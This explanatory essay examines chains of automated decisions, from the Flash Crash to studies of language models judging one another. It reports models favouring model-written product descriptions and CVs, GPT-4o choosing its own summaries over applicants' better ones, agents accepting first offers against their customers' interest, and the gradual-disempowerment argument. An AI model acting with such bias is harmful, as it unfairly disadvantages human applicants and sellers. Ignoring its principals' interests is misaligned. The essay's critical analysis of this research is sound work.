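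That figure is hard to interpret by itself. If ten employers each rejected half their applicants at random, about one person in 1,000 would be rejected every time, but if they each rejected 70 per cent, nearly three in 100 would. The study compared its data with what independent decisions would produce and found a systematic difference. Some of those people might have been weak candidates whom ten human recruiters would also have rejected. But each recruiter could have reached a different decision, which matters to someone like Behm. The same concern arises with language models that share errors.

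### Which of the critics' arguments fit?

Wiener's argument about speed fits the Flash Crash very well, since the E-Mini fell 1.7 per cent in the last 15 seconds of its decline and it took months to work out what had happened. His argument about stated objectives fits more of the cases. The mutual fund wanted a good price but told its program to sell at 9 per cent of the trading volume, and bordeebook wanted a profit but told its program to charge 1.27 times another seller's price. Both programs received plenty of feedback, but it came from other programs that were reacting to them.

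The fear with the strongest support is that everyone would answer for one link and nobody for the whole chain. Dwork and Ilvento proved that this can happen even when every link works as it should. There is less support for reverse adaptation. The mutual fund settled for a target its program could easily measure, but none of this research shows people giving up their original aims. These cases also have little to do with mercy or dignity, since people mostly lost money or a fair chance at a job.

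Some of the best remedies were automatic. The five-second pause was a program, and in June 2010 the SEC approved another that stops trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price has moved 10 per cent in the previous five. The pause serves the same purpose as the inventory kept between workshops in Ellul's old factories, and five minutes also gives people time to telephone somebody. But regulators added the rule for individual shares only after some had sold for a penny, which is the weakness Wiener saw in failsafe devices. The market-wide trading halts that already existed were not triggered that day.

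Most chains of programs run without incident. Even during the worst 20 minutes of the Flash Crash, more than 98 per cent of the shares traded changed hands within 10 per cent of their earlier price. But nobody has a good count of the failures, because people mainly notice the ridiculous ones. Eisen looked into a book priced at $1.7 million, and he probably wouldn't have if the two programs had settled at $60. An extra 3 cents on a litre of petrol is just as easy to miss, and economists found it only by studying a record of the stations' prices.

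## What happens when AI systems judge and deal with one another?

The two programs that priced the book about flies gave each other one number a day. A language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of human writing to read and produce ordinary text, can send another model a paragraph that includes reasons. This bears on the complaint that one machine can pass to the next only what somebody has coded.

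### A note about the hospital

Suppose the furniture shop in the tenancy case replaces its billing program with a language model. When the man's sister phones, the model adds a note to his file saying that he is in hospital and will pay when he comes home. The credit bureau's model copies the note, and the letting agency's model reads it together with the record of three missed payments. The chain can pass on this explanation without anyone having to create a code for illness, and it can do the same for another applicant who missed his payments because he was paying for his brother's funeral.

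So it is false that only coded facts get through a chain like this. Neisser's point that a computer can deal only with circumstances its programmer anticipated is also weaker, because a model trained on millions of pages about illness, debt and grief can respond sensibly to a case its designers never thought of. It can also write that punishing a man for being ill is unfair. It learned to write such things from people, so the chain contains human values in at least this form.

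The man may still not get his flat. Each model may shorten what it receives, and a summary written for lenders may leave out any mention of the hospital. The agency may have told its model to refuse anybody with three missed payments. The model may also read the note and give it no weight, as GPT-4o did with the sympathetic portrait of the defendant in Posner and Saran's experiment.

Reasons in ordinary language are also easy to invent. The man who spent his money at the races could have a model write a moving, false letter about a hospital. Once everybody can do that, an agency has good reason to ignore letters. A code for illness is cruder, but the shop could ask for a doctor's certificate before entering it.

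Language carries style as well as reasons. A letter, unlike a billing record, can be fluent or clumsy, and that can affect the reader's decision. Researchers have studied this effect more than any other in models that judge text.

### Choosing between two descriptions

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models favour things that language models have described. They collected descriptions of 109 products from an online shop, the abstracts of 100 scientific papers and Wikipedia's plot summaries of 250 films, all written by people. Five models then wrote their own versions. For the products, GPT-4 first reduced each seller's description to a list of features, so that the model writing the new version did not receive the seller's prose.

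The researchers then asked each of the same five models to recommend one of two products, papers or films. Both texts in a pair described the same item, but one was written by a person and the other by a model. The researchers presented each pair in both orders. Thirteen research assistants also chose between such texts without knowing who had written them. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the model's version.

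| Item described | GPT-4's text, chosen by people | GPT-4's text, chosen by models | GPT-3.5's text, chosen by people | GPT-3.5's text, chosen by models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 36 | 89 | 29 | 66 |
| Scientific papers | 61 | 78 | 49 | 60 |
| Films | 58 | 70 | 57 | 56 |

Laurito and colleagues counted as bias only the gap between how often models and people chose the AI-written descriptions. If people had also chosen GPT-4's product descriptions 89 per cent of the time, the obvious explanation would be that GPT-4 writes better advertisements. The gap is very large for products, modest for papers and films described by GPT-4, and absent for films described by GPT-3.5.

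Both texts described the same product, so a model in the experiment could not choose a worse one. The bias would do harm if two sellers offered different products and a model recommended the worse one because a model wrote its description. The experiment did not test how much better a product has to be before a model recommends it despite its human-written description.

### Were the human raters a fair comparison?

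The human side of the comparison is the weakest part of the study, as the researchers acknowledge. Only six assistants judged each kind of item, and they were not real customers. They could also say they had no preference, whereas the models had to choose.

An earlier version of the study, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, gives the raw counts, which show why that option matters. For abstracts by GPT-3.5, people chose the model's text 114 times and the scientist's 100 times, and had no preference 35 times. The researchers reported the first figure as a share of all 249 answers:

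114 ÷ 249 ≈ 46 per cent

This counts every "no preference" against the model's text. When the selecting model gave no clear answer, however, they left the answer out. Treating people the same way gives

114 ÷ 214 ≈ 53 per cent

The eight models tested at that stage averaged about 58 per cent on the same abstracts, so most of the gap between humans and models disappears, and the finding about papers looks much less secure. The finding about products survives the objection, because for descriptions written by GPT-3.5 the same correction raises the human figure only from 29 to 34 per cent, while the models averaged about 67.

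Yu's (2025) letter to the journal, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, raised a different doubt, that the models might be responding to better writing, since the human texts could be less clear and concise even when they contained the same facts. If so, some of the apparent bias would be a reasonable response to quality. Yu also thought it unclear whether to correct the models or give more people access to them.

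Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that these were not amateur texts, because sellers often hire professionals and scientists work hard on their abstracts. They had included human raters to allow for differences in quality. They argued that calling model-written text "effective" because models choose it, even though people do not, restates the problem without explaining it. They agreed with Yu that the study needed more raters, and more varied ones.

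This is a good answer for products, but it makes human preference the standard of quality. The study of model sentencing had a similar problem when it treated the judges' average as the correct sentence. Six people may all dislike advertising language, whether or not the product is good.

Laurito and colleagues could not rule out another explanation for the models' choices, that the models were marking down signs of a writer's class, race or nationality, which are common in human prose and rare in a model's. The letting agent in the tenancy case could hear an applicant's accent over the telephone, and a machine may pick up similar signs from written language, though not from a bare score of 540.

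### Its own writing, or any model's?

A model might favour all model-written text or only its own. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used the original data to test which. The same five models had written the texts and chosen between them, so each had judged its own writing and that of the four others. A model that favours its own writing should choose it more often than expected, given how often all the models choose those texts and how often that model chooses model-written text in general.

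Over 21,828 valid choices, models chose their own writing only about 2 percentage points more often than expected, which could easily be chance. An effect much above 4 points is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77 and 95 per cent of the time.

Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and discloses that the question is relevant to its business. The counts are public, though, so others can check the calculation. Research on other tasks is mixed; in a study Żatuchin cites of 20 models judging answers of equal quality, eight favoured their own answers and nine marked them down.

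The re-analysis also found that the order of the texts often settled the choice. Where the records allowed a check, the typical model picked the same position both times for about 40 per cent of the items, whichever text was there. Such a habit can hide a preference. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that takes the first text 80 per cent of the time and otherwise chooses the model-written one nine times in ten. With the order reversed for half of the trials, it would choose the model-written text in

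0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

of them, which looks like a slight leaning. A seller whose description loses because it came second has lost for a reason that has nothing to do with machines favouring machines, or with the product.

If the judging models share a taste, a seller needs only one good model to write descriptions that suit them all. That lowers what Laurito and colleagues call a "gate tax", the price of getting past the machines. It also means that somebody who writes without a model can't avoid the disadvantage by finding a machine with different taste.

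### CVs

Job applicants already use language models to write their CVs, and employers use them to sort those CVs. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 CVs that people had written before such models were common. They removed the opening summary from each and had several models write a new one from the rest. A model then saw only its own summary and the person's, which described the same career, and picked the stronger.

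After adjusting for length, tone, grammar and other measurable features, Xu and colleagues report a bias of 67 to 82 per cent for the larger models. The figure is the difference between how often a model picks its own summary and how often it picks the other. A bias of 82 per cent, the result for GPT-4o, therefore means that the model chose its own summary about 91 times in 100:

0.91 − 0.09 = 0.82

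The smallest model tested showed no such bias. Eighteen people also compared some of the summaries. GPT-4o and two other large models consistently chose their own version even where these people thought the applicant's was better. This is stronger evidence of bias than a statistical adjustment provides, because measurable features can't capture everything that makes a summary good. But only three people judged each kind of comparison.

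Xu and colleagues call this self-preference, but comparing a model's text with a person's cannot show whether the model favours its own writing or model-written text in general. Comparing models with one another can, and their results there were mixed. DeepSeek-V3 tended to favour its own summaries, but GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's over its own about 70 per cent of the time. When the researchers used people's judgements as the standard of quality, none of the models showed a statistically significant preference for itself. These results fit a shared preference for model-written text better than they fit self-preference.

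To see how the bias might affect applicants, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each run, a model chose four finalists from ten CVs. Five CVs had summaries written by people, and the other five were for the same applicants but had summaries written by the model. Applicants who used the screening model to write their summaries were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The differences were largest in fields such as sales and accounting.

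Real employers do not receive two versions of every applicant. Some applicants have ten years' experience and others have none, and a screening model would presumably take that into account, so the effect of style is probably smaller in practice. Human employers also reward good prose. Xu and colleagues cite earlier research in which help from a writing program increased applicants' chances of being hired.

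Telling GPT-4o to ignore who had written the summaries and judge only their quality cut its bias from 82 to 61 per cent, and the same instruction cut another model's from 79 to 30. Letting two small models vote alongside GPT-4o cut its bias to 30 per cent.

The second remedy is less impressive than it looks. Suppose the two small models had simply tossed coins. Both would have voted against GPT-4o a quarter of the time, so its own summary would have won in

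0.91 × 0.75 + 0.09 × 0.25 = 0.705

of the comparisons. The bias would have fallen to 41 per cent without anybody judging anything. The real panel did better than that, but random votes reverse good decisions as readily as biased ones. An employer who used this remedy would need to check whether the panel could still recognise a strong applicant.

### Asking a second model

A more natural safeguard is to have one company's model check another company's model. This works only if the two models make different mistakes. Similarly, the officers facing false missile alarms needed data from outside the faulty computer.

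Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how independent models are of one another. One of their data sets contained the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong answers, so two models that were both wrong would pick the same answer a third of the time if they were guessing. They did so about 60 per cent of the time. In a second set, with 349 models and more answers to choose from, models that were both wrong picked the same answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent if they were guessing.

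Suppose an official accepts an answer whenever two models agree, and both models are wrong on the same 30 questions. If their mistakes were random, he would accept about 10 wrong answers. At the rate of agreement Kim and colleagues found, he would accept 18, and he would probably feel surer of them than if he had asked only one model.

Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. The second finding is more troubling because an organisation that wants a reliable second opinion will usually pay for two of the best models. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and well-informed people also tend to fall for the same ones. But the official still needs to know that two models' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

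Shared errors also distort results when one model grades another's work. The grader accepts a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, so it tends to overrate models weaker than itself. It underrates stronger models because it marks down their correct answers to questions it would have got wrong.

Kim and colleagues then had 20 models rate CVs for particular jobs. In their simulated market, each firm used a model picked at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked people at random, the proportion with no interview anywhere would have been

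0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003

or about 3 in 1,000. With the language models, it was about 20 per cent.

Much of this could be sound judgement. The firms all used the same job description, so 20 perfect recruiters would all have rejected the same 75 per cent of applicants. The evidence of shared error comes from a separate comparison of the models' ratings with people's. When one model rated an applicant higher than a person had, other models tended to do the same, with a correlation of roughly 0.65. This figure may overstate shared error, because if the person's rating was wrong, every accurate model will appear to be wrong in the same direction.

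The results weaken the reassurance that firms ranking applicants with the same algorithm could simply buy from different suppliers. Doing so would cut the share of applicants shut out from 75 per cent to 20 per cent, but it would not make the firms' decisions independent.

### Agents that buy and sell

In these experiments one model judged a finished text. An AI agent, which takes a series of actions to complete a task, can also ask questions and make deals. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft, simulated a market in which agents for customers dealt with agents for businesses. A customer's agent might look for a restaurant that serves empanadas and has free parking. It could search a catalogue, send messages, receive offers and pay.

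Such a market could partly solve the problem of missing codes. A restaurant's listing may omit parking, so a customer who cares about it has to telephone. An agent can ask fifty restaurants about parking, or about things nobody thought to list, with almost no effort.

The best models came close to getting customers the greatest possible benefit when search results were ideal, but they did much worse as the market grew. Every model also strongly tended to accept the first offer it received, which gave a quick reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a good one. Suppose one restaurant answers in one second with a meal worth €2 more to the customer than its price, and another answers in three seconds with a meal worth €8 more. An agent that takes the first offer saves two seconds but costs its customer €6 in value.

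Unlike Wiener's bottle factory, these agents had the right stated objective, since the researchers had asked them to do the best they could for their customers. Their habit of taking the first offer came from training, not from a rule someone wrote. The weights in Samuel's checkers program also came from training, but they helped the program win.

If real agents behaved this way, restaurants would gain more by spending money on faster replies than on better food. Restaurant owners would be changing their aims to suit the machines, which Winner called reverse adaptation. The market's owner could reduce the damage by holding all the offers for a minute and presenting them in random order. An agent might still favour the first offer on the list, but no restaurant could secure that place by buying a faster computer.

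The customers, restaurants and contractors in this market were invented, so the study cannot show how often real purchases would go wrong. People also tend to choose from the top of a list, and a customer in a hurry may not compare fifty restaurants. Companies are nevertheless preparing for this kind of trade. Bansal and colleagues mention a Google system for payments by agents that more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, helped to develop.

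### Would institutions still need people?

Jan Kulveit, who worked on the experiments with product descriptions, also co-wrote a paper making a much broader argument about machines dealing with machines. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people could lose their influence over society without any machine seizing power.

Institutions serve people, the argument goes, partly because laws and elections make them and partly because they need people to take part. A company needs workers, who can leave, and customers, who can shop elsewhere. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army. So even leaders who care nothing for the public have to give it some of what it wants. If AI systems can do the work, each employer has a reason to use them as soon as they are cheaper than people, and each replacement slightly reduces what institutions lose by neglecting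 people.

Suppose a town gets €80 million of its €100 million budget from taxes on its residents' wages. If a tenth of the residents move away because the schools are bad, the town loses €8 million. If automated businesses later provide €80 million and wages only €10 million, the same departure costs the town €1 million. Even if the council members are decent people, they now have much less reason to repair the schools.

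Kulveit and colleagues extend Mumford's point about disobedient workers to the economy and other large parts of society at once. They conclude that the result could be an existential catastrophe, from which humanity could not recover. Their argument also resembles the one about the tenancy chain, since no firm intends the outcome.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this paper and a similar one, observes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technical progress in AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* contains a partial answer, because it holds that people could lose influence without any single transformative advance. But the argument still requires machines to keep taking over work that institutions now depend on people to do. If progress stopped while people were still indispensable in many jobs, they would keep much of their bargaining power.

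*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) restates the scenario more narrowly, as a path from widespread use of AI to people losing their jobs and being unable to afford necessities. This version is easier to test, but it depends on a forecast of mass unemployment, and such forecasts can fail badly, as Leavitt and Whisler's prediction about middle managers did. It also suggests an easier remedy, which is for a government to tax the machines' owners and pay everybody an income. That would keep people fed, but according to the broader argument they would still be in a weak position, because they would depend on a payment they could defend only with their votes.

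Votes may matter more than this argument allows. Many countries pay pensions to retired people and support others who have never been able to work, although no employer needs either group. Defenders of the argument can reply that pensioners live among relatives, officials and soldiers whose cooperation the state does need, so their treatment doesn't show what would happen if the state needed nobody's cooperation. No country has been in that position, so the reply is as hard to test as Wiener's warning about machines that learn from war games.

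The experiments with descriptions and CVs suggest one possible mechanism. Laurito and colleagues suggest that if agents trade on their own account and favour model-written offers, they may gradually come to deal mostly with one another. They describe this as speculative, and their data show only which of two texts a model picks, not who ends up with money or power. The models tested are also old. Current models may not have the same bias, and their makers may be able to train it away.

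Competition might correct it too, as Burck expected competition to punish firms that left their decisions to machines. Laurito and colleagues cite the economist Gary Becker's argument that under perfect competition the effects of prejudice disappear over time, because a rival can profit by hiring the people prejudiced employers overlook. An employer could profit in the same way by having staff read the plainly written CVs. But it would first have to suspect that its screening model was discarding good applicants, and its staff would not have seen those applicants' CVs.
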